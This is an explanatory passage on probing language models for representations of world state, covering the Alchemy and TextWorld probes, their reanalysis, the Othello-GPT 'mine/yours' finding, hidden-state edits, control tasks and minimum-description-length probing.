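Li, Nye and Andreas took their second world from TextWorld. They ran three automatic players, one perfect and two partly random, through generated games and collected 4,000 transcripts from 79 worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for evaluation. Some facts were unknown, and the simulator did not supply the labels for these. Instead, they trained a separate neural network to infer the true facts from a transcript, and marked a fact as unknown when the network was not confident. They wanted to allow for regularities that an experienced player would pick up, but the network can label a fact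 as known because most games share it, even if nothing in the transcript implies it. They had also considered a simpler rule, which would count a fact as known only if the player had seen or directly affected the object.

Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to continue the texts and then froze them. Both models have an encoder, which turns the whole text into hidden states, and a decoder, which generates the output from them. Unlike the left-to-right models described earlier, the encoder uses words on both sides of each token, so the hidden states at a beaker's first mention can reflect later instructions.

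The probe had three parts. To test whether the first beaker holds two units of green liquid, the proposition embedder runs the sentence "the first beaker has 2 green" through the same encoder and averages the hidden states into one vector, *e*. The localizer decides where in the original text to look. For Alchemy it averages the hidden states over the initial description of that beaker, which gives a vector *h*. The classifier then computes a score for each possible content of the beaker,

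*e* · (*Wh* + *b*),

and picks the content with the highest score. The table of weights *W* and the constants *b* are all that training adjusts. The TextWorld probe works in a similar way, but averages over every mention of an object and gives three scores, for true, false and unknown.

Li, Nye and Andreas reported the share of entities for which the probe got every fact right and the share of texts for which it got the whole state right. An entity is a beaker in Alchemy and an object or a pair of objects in TextWorld. They also applied the probe to weakened models and compared the probe with two guesses that use no language model. All figures are percentages.

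| What the prediction comes from | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned model without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
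| Model with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The two measures can differ widely even when they describe the same performance. If a probe is right about each beaker 75.5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right in about 14 per cent of texts (0.755⁷), which is almost exactly what T5 achieved.

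Removing pretraining hurt the probe's scores more than removing fine-tuning did. Li, Nye and Andreas concluded that the models had learned to represent world states mostly from ordinary text. They also argued that the probe was not just matching words, because word matching would do no better than guessing that nothing had changed.

### Making the model treat two beakers as empty

Li, Nye and Andreas also intervened on the model's hidden states. They wrote two texts with the same initial description, followed by the complete draining of beaker 1 in the first text and beaker 2 in the second. They encoded both texts and replaced the hidden states at the description of beaker 2 in the first encoding with those from the second. No text had produced this mixture, but if the hidden states encode the beakers' contents, it should represent a world in which both beakers are empty.

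The decoder then wrote the next instruction. An instruction was consistent with an empty beaker if it did not involve mixing, draining or pouring that beaker. The table gives the share of T5's instructions consistent with each possibility. The texts and the fine-tuning data for this test came from templates so that a program could check the instructions.

| Encoding that the decoder received | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
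|---|---|---|---|
| First text, which drains beaker 1 | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Second text, which drains beaker 2 | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixture of the two | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

The share of BART's instructions consistent with both beakers being empty rose to 57.7 per cent, from 20.4 and 16.1 per cent. After the edit, 15.5 per cent of T5's instructions and 35.2 per cent of BART's were still inconsistent with beaker 2 being empty. A later paper, *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), says that the models "never" generated instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

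### Where the 75 per cent came from

Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy result by checking which beakers the probe got right. One of their examples shows why this matters. The first beaker holds one unit of green liquid, the second two of red and the third three of red. Somebody pours the third into the first and mixes them.

| Beaker | Before | After | What a probe needs to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
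| First | 1 green | 4 brown | Both amounts, both colours and the effect of mixing |
| Second | 2 red | 2 red | The initial description |
| Third | 3 red | Empty | That somebody emptied it |

In the evaluation, 62.7 per cent of the beaker states were unchanged from the start, and another 24.9 per cent were of beakers that had held liquid and were now empty. Kim and Schuster called both kinds trivial. An unchanged beaker requires no tracking, and a "drain" instruction often gives away the final state. Only the remaining 12.4 per cent tested whether the model had combined an instruction with the earlier contents. The probe was right on 86.8 per cent of the trivial cases and 3.1 per cent of the others.

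| Kind of case | Share of cases | Accuracy | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% | 0.876 × 86.8 = 76.0 |
| Changed in some other way | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.124 × 3.1 = 0.4 |
| All | 100% | | 76.4 |

The total is about a point above the published scores, and Kim and Schuster do not explain this small gap. More than 99 per cent of the correct answers came from trivial cases.

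In Li, Nye and Andreas's own error analysis for BART, the probe was right on 86.7 per cent of unchanged beakers and 55.4 per cent of changed ones. Weighted by the share of beakers in each group, these average 75.0 per cent (0.627 × 86.7 + 0.373 × 55.4), which is the main accuracy figure they reported.

The BART probe's accuracy of 55.4 per cent on changed beakers probably overstates how well it tracked their contents, because the changed beakers include the emptied ones. If it got only 3.1 per cent of the harder cases right, it must have been right on about 81 per cent of the emptied beakers to reach that average. When it was wrong, it predicted the initial contents 36.8 per cent of the time and an empty beaker the other 63.2 per cent. It therefore behaved much like a detector with two outputs, "as before" and "empty". A perfect detector of this kind would have scored 87.6 per cent, well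 above either model's probe.

The division into trivial and non-trivial cases is somewhat rough. Kim and Schuster say that a reader can often ignore the initial state of an emptied beaker, but they count every such beaker as trivial. Long and colleagues deliberately encouraged instructions that depend on context. To follow "throw the rest out", a reader has to know which beaker the previous instruction used, and "Pour the last red beaker" requires knowing which beakers are red. Some of the 24.9 per cent may therefore have needed real tracking. Many of the remaining 12.4 per cent tested the arithmetic and colour mixing mentioned earlier as well as tracking.

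### What the reanalysis leaves standing

The probe did detect something about the changes. On T5 it beat the guess that nothing had changed by 12.8 percentage points and the model with random weights by 10.6. Nearly all its correct answers about changed beakers involved emptied ones, so the pretrained models most likely marked a beaker's description when a later instruction emptied it. Whether a beaker is empty is a state variable, although a much coarser one than its exact contents.

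The hidden states may have contained more information about the world state than the linear probe could read. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same hidden states, it got 53.5 per cent of whole states right, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe and none for a decoder reading a model with random weights. This suggests the information was there, but such a powerful decoder may have worked out part of the state itself. States also contain fewer than one non-trivial beaker on average (12.4 per cent of seven is 0.87), so a decoder could get many whole states right without working out any non-trivial beakers.

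In an appendix, Kim and Schuster extend the criticism to the other two experiments. In TextWorld, some facts never varied, and always giving the most common training answer scored well. The probe still made only about a quarter as many errors as this strategy. It also did not simply memorise the facts that never varied. With BART, its most frequent errors were about which room lies north, south, east or west of another, even though this layout was the same in every game. It got 11.8 per cent of these wrong, compared with 1.2 per cent of statements about what is inside what. However, neither paper reports a separate score for facts that a player's actions changed, so the probe's advantage might come mostly from objects that stayed where the opening description had put them.

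The intervention has a narrower problem. Li, Nye and Andreas took the replacement hidden states from text in which the beaker was always drained completely, so the new state was always "empty". Kim and Schuster argue that the experiment therefore mainly shows that the word "drain" affects the hidden states at the beaker's description, and through them the next instruction. They recommend repeating it with operations that do not reveal the final state. For example, researchers could transplant the hidden states for a beaker that had gone from one unit of red to three, and check whether the model then treats the beaker as holding three. The original result still shows that the decoder uses a signal stored at the beaker's description, but not that this signal includes amounts and colours.

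*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) tested use of the state in a different way, with the same BART set-up. In 100 constructed cases, the model ranked possible next instructions, only some of which were feasible in the current state. Its top choice was feasible 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 45.6 per cent for random choices. The test is small, with a sampling error of about five points, so it does not rule out some use of the state. It also requires more detailed knowledge of the state than the intervention did. To avoid a beaker that the text has just drained, a model only needs to know that it is empty, but to judge whether three units can be drained from another beaker, it needs to know whether that beaker holds at least three.

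Toshniwal also trained BART to write out the true state as a second task. This version got 92.2 per cent of beakers and 57.8 per cent of whole states right, and chose a feasible instruction 70 per cent of the time. If the mix of cases was the same as in the reanalysis, 87.6 per cent of cases were trivial. Even if the model got all of those right, it must also have got at least 37 per cent of the non-trivial cases right to reach 92.2 per cent (4.6 of the remaining 12.4 points). So a model of BART's size can learn to track the beakers. The original score of 75 per cent doesn't show this, because a model could score higher by getting only the trivial cases right.

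### Sampling and scoring the changes

Alchemy contains few changes per beaker partly because Long and colleagues wanted people to write "it" instead of "beaker 2", so their program was more likely to choose beakers that recent instructions had used. Repeatedly acting on the same beaker leaves the others unchanged, and each instruction changes at most two of the seven. A program for a probing study should instead sample operations so that many of the probed variables take new values, and so that each new value depends on the previous state.

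Even then, most operations will leave most objects unchanged, so the study should score changed and unchanged variables separately. A probe that always repeats the initial state will score 100 per cent on the unchanged variables and zero on the changed ones, whatever the proportion of each. Changed variables whose values can be inferred from a single instruction, such as the emptied beakers, should also have their own score.

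Kim and Schuster reported their box task this way and also broke accuracy down by how many operations had affected each box. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial description, so they did well on boxes that still matched it and scored close to zero on the rest. GPT-3 also tended to repeat the initial description, but its accuracy fell as more operations affected a box, even when the box still matched that description. Scores on changed boxes alone would not have shown this difference.

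A study also has to specify which earlier state it measures change against. Kim and Schuster compare each box with its initial contents, which shows whether a model is only copying the opening description. Liu compares each state with the one a sentence earlier, which shows whether the decoded state changes at the right moment. If somebody moves a key in the first sentence and nobody touches it for the next ten, then during those ten sentences its location counts as changed under the first definition and unchanged under the second.

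A key that moves from Box A to Box B and back ends where it started, so a model that ignored both moves would still give the right answer. Kim and Schuster counted the operations that affected each variable, which distinguishes this key from one that never moved.

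## In what terms should the state be described to the probe?

Researchers who know the true state after every sentence or move still have to choose the labels that the probe will report. On a game board, a disc can be labelled by its colour, black or white, or by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other. But for linear probes on one well-studied network, switching from the first kind of label to the second raised accuracy from about 75 per cent to over 99 per cent.

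The network is Othello-GPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier. Its world is small enough to show exactly why a probe failed.

### Othello-GPT and the first probes

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

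In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token, and each hidden state had 512 entries. On new games, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised sequences, they trained another copy on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its illegal-move rate was still 0.02 per cent.

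These rates count only the top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network assigned to all illegal moves. The total rose as games went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer, or about 13 wrong squares per board. The lowest error rate on a network with random weights was 26.7 per cent, so training the network had apparently made little difference.

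Li and colleagues then tried a probe with two layers, softmax(*W*₁ReLU(*W*₂*h*)). *W*₂ takes weighted sums of the hidden state *h*, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and *W*₁ takes weighted sums of what remains. This probe can respond to combinations of features that a linear probe cannot. Its error rate fell to 1.7 per cent at Othello-GPT's seventh layer, or about one wrong square per board. On the random network it stayed between 25.4 and 26.4 per cent, so the probe's extra power alone did not explain the result. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

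### Changing one disc in the hidden state

To test whether the network used this representation, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a board *B*′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and changed the hidden state *x* in small steps:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output and *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe assigns low probability to the labels of *B*′. The derivative gives how *L* would change with each entry of *x*, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same kind of step to adjust the probe's weights, but the edit keeps the weights fixed and changes the hidden state until the probe predicts *B*′.

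The edit was applied at the last move, from a chosen layer through to the final one. Editing only one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour.

If *B*′ had *N* legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's *N* most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The two-layer probe had therefore found something that affected the network's moves.

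### Mine, yours or empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on 1,000 held-out games, higher than the two-layer probe had reached with black and white labels.

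Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same difference in a network they trained themselves. The table shows the accuracy of their linear probes.

| Layer | Black, white or empty | Mine, yours or empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
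| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

Even the 75 per cent in the middle column overstates how well those probes distinguished the disc colours. Halfway through a game, 30 of the 64 squares, or 47 per cent, are empty. A probe that correctly classified every empty square and assigned colours to the discs at random would score about 73 per cent (47 + 53/2).

### Why the new labels make the problem linear

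Two moves are enough to show the difference. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps E5 and turns it white.

Suppose the hidden state contains a number *m* for each occupied square, equal to +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Another number *t* is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

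| Position | Square | Colour | Relative label | *m* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After C5, White to move | D4 | Black | Yours | −1 | −1 |
| After C5, White to move | E4 | White | Mine | +1 | −1 |
| After E6, Black to move | D4 | Black | Mine | +1 | +1 |
| After E6, Black to move | E4 | White | Yours | −1 | +1 |

Neither disc changes colour, but both change their relative label because the turn has passed to the other player. E5 changes from black to white, but its relative label stays "yours".

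A linear probe for "mine" or "yours" only has to read *m*. A linear probe for colour would have to compute *am* + *bt* + *c*, using the same constants for every position, and output "black" when the result is positive. The two black cases require −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* > 0, which together imply *c* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which together imply *c* < 0. No constants satisfy both conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a function a linear classifier cannot learn.

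A two-layer probe can solve it. For instance, ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. Nanda suggests in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original two-layer probe did something like this. If so, the nonlinear step was in the probe, and the network's representation was linear.

Nanda supported this explanation by training linear probes on only the odd-numbered or only the even-numbered moves. The same player always moves within each half, so colour is either *m* throughout or −*m* throughout, and the probes were almost perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other half when he reversed their answers. The original linear probes had failed because they were trained on both halves together.

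He found the new labels by examining the network. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves it responded when those colours were reversed. In hindsight, the relative description suits the task. If every disc on the board changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's, so a network that predicts moves for both players can use one set of rules for "mine" and "yours". The network also has some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, that draw only on moves by the player about to move, and others that draw only on the opponent's.

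### Editing by addition

The linear probe also allowed a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction to the hidden state at every layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

For example, to turn an opponent's disc on D4 into the current player's, they used the direction for "D4 is mine" as *w*. They scored the edits as in the earlier study.

| Change to one square | Errors without an edit | Errors after gradient edit | Errors after adding a vector |
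|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Square becomes empty | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector therefore worked at least as well as the gradient method. A gradient method can change the hidden state in ways that are hard to interpret, but the researchers specified the vector's direction in advance.

The board does not account for all of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's leading moves were all legal. From about move 30, the leading moves were sometimes all legal before the probe could read the whole board, and this happened more often as the game continued. It still happened when they required the probe to read only 90 per cent of the squares correctly, or only the squares that made each move legal.

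Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut that needs only part of the board. Edits after move 30 still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board has some effect. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction, in which case a probe for the whole board would describe only one of them.

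### More than one description can work

Probes succeed when the state is described as "mine" and "yours", but other descriptions can also be correct. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. These scored up to 97.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced the errors in predicted moves from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore encodes a change to the board as well as the resulting position.

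Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, described the same board in a more structured way. A standard linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Their probe instead learns one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each label, and turns the hidden state into a table **B** that links them. The score for a square *s* having label *c* is

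**r**ₛᵀ**B** **f**꜀.

The probe uses the same three label vectors for all 64 squares. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and edits based on it left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues could also recover the directions of separately trained linear probes from this probe's weights. The 192 facts about squares may therefore be a simplified view of a representation that combines squares with labels.

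Cao and colleagues described the state in terms of moves instead of squares. Their linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and separated three types of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and playing out of turn. They did not edit these features, so it remains unclear whether the network uses them to choose its moves.

### What a failed probe rules out

The Othello results published before 2023 ruled out only a linear representation of the board in terms of black and white. A reasonable reader could have concluded from them that the network had no linear representation of the board at all. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the obvious terms to a person looking at the board.

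A probing study should therefore try several descriptions of a state before reporting that it is missing. In the box example, these could include the key's box number, whether the key and the coin are together, and whether the key is in the box that the text is about to describe. The last option resembles the probes of Tang and colleagues, which were far better at detecting whether an object was in the box about to be listed than at identifying which box it was in. That contrast may have a different cause from the contrast in Othello, because the model may not encode where everything else is at a token where it needs only one box's contents.

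A probe can also fail because the same description corresponds to different directions in the hidden state. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games that differed in their rules or in their tokens for the squares. In one variant, a move deleted trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every game. When a network had learned two games with different rules, a probe trained on one could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as the other game's own probe.

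The results differed when the two games had the same rules but scrambled tokens. The matching probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Fitting a rotation to random directions gave 0.68, so part of the increase was automatic, but the rotation also closed most of the gap between 0.68 and 1. A researcher who applied the first game's probe to the second without the rotation could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the second board.

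Something similar happens in ordinary language models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* tested whether Qwen3 models encoded a hidden map from a sequence of fruit names. Probes recovered the map equally well with or without worked examples in the prompt, but probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them because the representation had moved to other directions. Researchers should train a new probe in the new setting before treating such a failure as evidence against a description.

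### Can researchers avoid choosing a description?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing models with each other. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and learned a mapping that aligned one model's hidden states with another's, which requires no board labels. Across the seven pairs they report, the average similarity after alignment ranged from 69.2 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the pair, the data and the method.

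Yuan and Søgaard regard alignment between models as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. However, two models could also align because both encode the list of moves, or the number of moves so far. The models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on the random games their top choice of move was illegal between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, despite their high similarity scores. Alignment shows that models share something, but identifying it as the board still requires a description of the board.

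### Guarding against false positives

Trying many descriptions also makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass by chance. If 20 wrong descriptions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Trying several layers and types of probe increases the risk further.

The usual protection is to choose the description, layer and probe on one set of texts, then score that choice once on another. Garg (2026) did this for layers and probes when he retested Othello-GPT in *How High Is 0.6?*, using 60 per cent of the games for training, 20 per cent for selection and 20 per cent for the final test.

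A probe can score well on held-out texts just because the description is easy to predict. To check for this, Garg trained classifiers on summaries of the moves, without using the network. The most detailed summary recorded who had placed each disc and when, but left out all flips. A classifier using this summary predicted "black", "white" or "empty" with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for his linear probe on the network. For "mine", "yours" or "empty", the classifier reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. Since both sets of labels were about equally easy to predict without the network, an easier target does not explain the probe's improvement. Garg recommends specifying the target and the baseline before looking at any probe scores.

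Editing the hidden state provides a further check, because it tests a prediction that the probe was not trained on. A direction that matched "D4 is mine" only by chance would not be expected to produce the right set of legal moves when added to the hidden state. Hazineh and colleagues also found cases in which accurate probes failed this check. In a one-layer network, a linear probe could read most of the board, but edits based on it did not change the predicted moves as expected. In their eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no clear effect in the last two, where the probes were most accurate. By those layers, the network may already have used its representation of the board to compute its moves, so the failure does not show that the description was wrong.

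## How can one tell the model's work from the probe's?

A powerful probe may itself compute the state of the world from hidden states that only record the text. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state that if a representation keeps all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from it. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

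### A decoder that did the tracking itself

A study by Liu shows how much a decoder can contribute to a probing result. It used bAbI, synthetic stories in which four people walk between six rooms and carry three objects. Liu ran the stories through the language model Qwen2.5-7B, saved the layer-14 hidden state at the end of each sentence, and tried to recover every object's location after each sentence.

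A linear probe that read one hidden state at a time was right 42.0 per cent of the time. Liu then used one decoder to predict where each person was and another to predict who held each object. A fixed rule placed each held object with its holder and left every other object where it was. With a small neural network that still read one sentence at a time, this method raised accuracy only to 46.2 per cent.

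The large improvement came when the decoder also modelled how one state follows another. Liu used a conditional random field, which scores a whole sequence of states *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ at once. Apart from a term for the starting state, the score adds up three quantities for each sentence *t*:

*u*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + *A*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + *B*ₜ(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

The first term scores the state using the current hidden state. *A* is a fixed table of how readily one state follows another, so it can capture a general tendency for things to stay put. With only these two terms, accuracy was 67.4 per cent. *B*ₜ also scores the change of state but depends on the current hidden state, so the decoder can favour a move to the garden when the sentence describes one. Adding *B*ₜ raised accuracy to 98.1 per cent.

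A short story shows why this last figure is weak evidence about the language model.

| Sentence | What the hidden state has to supply | Milk's location, as the decoder works it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | Mary is now in the kitchen | Unknown |
| Mary picked up the milk. | Mary now holds the milk | Kitchen |
| John went to the office. | John is now in the office | Kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | Mary is now in the garden | Garden |

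Every entry in the middle column comes from the current sentence alone. The decoder stores who holds the milk and applies the rule that the milk moves with Mary, so the language model does not have to do either.

Liu confirmed this with a control. He replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors for its tokens before any layer has processed them. The same decoder then scored 98.5 per cent, slightly more than the 98.1 per cent it scored with the hidden states. The hidden states therefore identify the event in each sentence, but the words themselves do so equally well. Another version of the decoder used no later sentences and still scored 97.3 per cent, so looking ahead does not explain the result. The decoder could still accumulate events from earlier sentences.

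The figures of 42.0 and 46.2 per cent are better evidence of what a single hidden state contains, because those decoders predicted people and objects without memory of earlier hidden states, though the second decoder's fixed rule carried forward the location of an object that nobody held. To interpret either figure, researchers would need to run the same decoder on the current sentence's input embeddings. If the decoder did better on the hidden states, the improvement would have to come from the model's processing of this sentence or the earlier ones.

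### Guesses and untrained networks

The simplest baselines involve no network. One always predicts the most common label, and another predicts that nothing has changed, which was right for 62.7 per cent of the beakers in Alchemy. A probe that beats both uses information beyond the frequency of the labels and the persistence of the initial state. But neither baseline uses the later instructions, so a probe that works out the state from those instructions itself would also beat them.

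An untrained network is a more demanding comparison because its random weights mix the word vectors together, and a probe may be able to recover a good deal of information about the words from the mixture. Suitable probes did clearly better on Othello-GPT than on its untrained copy. The gap can be much smaller for grammar. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. Accuracy was 97.2 per cent on the first layer and 96.6 per cent on the second, compared with 96.3 per cent on an untrained network using the same word vectors.

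If a probe scores higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the label easier to read. The trained network may have computed the state, or it may only have kept the words in a form that is easier to read. A tie is also hard to interpret, because two probes can reach the same score in different ways, as happened with the second layer of ELMo.

### Control tasks and selectivity

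Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. A control task uses the same inputs and possible labels as the real task but assigns the labels at random. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Since these tags follow no grammatical rule, the probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

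They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

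The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags, compared with 97.2 for the linear probe, but it could also memorise almost all the random ones. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help.

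The linear probe's selectivity also differed between ELMo's second layer (31.4) and the untrained network (20.6). The probe could memorise words much less easily from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that it must have relied more on information that ELMo had learned to represent.

However, accuracy on a control task may come partly from the model's hidden states rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a different kind of probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The probe can identify each word from the hidden states, and it needs this information to look up a random tag. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily words can be identified from the hidden states.

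For world states, the bigger problem is that this kind of control task doesn't require tracking changes. If "key" is always assigned the same random box, no move changes the correct label. A probe could fail to memorise such labels and still be able to learn what "move" does.

Researchers can design controls for shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels. In a study of which box holds a key,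 researchers could shuffle the key's locations among texts of the same length.

Another check for memorisation is to retrain the probe on fewer input dimensions. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used linear probes with up to 16,385 parameters to read whether a character's belief was true. They then reduced the hidden states to a few principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and retrained the probes. The smaller probes kept most of the accuracy, so memorisation was probably not the main explanation. But a small probe can still succeed by detecting a word that gives away the answer.

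### Counting the effort as well as the score

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to predict the labels. In its thought experiment, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the message is shorter when the probe gives the correct labels high probability.

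Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the number of bits Alice sends has to account for the probe as well. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels.

With 1,000 hidden states and three possible locations for the key, encoding the labels without a probe takes log₂3, or about 1.585, bits per label and 1,585 bits in total. The table compares a regularity that a probe learns quickly with one that it learns slowly.

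| Labels | Learned quickly | Learned slowly |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, without a probe | 158.5 bits | 158.5 bits |
| Next 400 | *p* = 0.5: 400.0 bits | *p* = 0.35: 605.8 bits |
| Last 500 | *p* = 0.9: 76.0 bits | *p* = 0.9: 76.0 bits |
| Total | 634.5 bits | 840.3 bits |

Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs more examples and has the longer code. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights, using more bits for those that need greater precision. The two codes gave similar results.

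They applied the method to ELMo, using a large probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths in the table are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| Probed vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

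On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags took 75 per cent more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong result for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags every time. Researchers who measure code length therefore have less need to search for a sufficiently selective probe.

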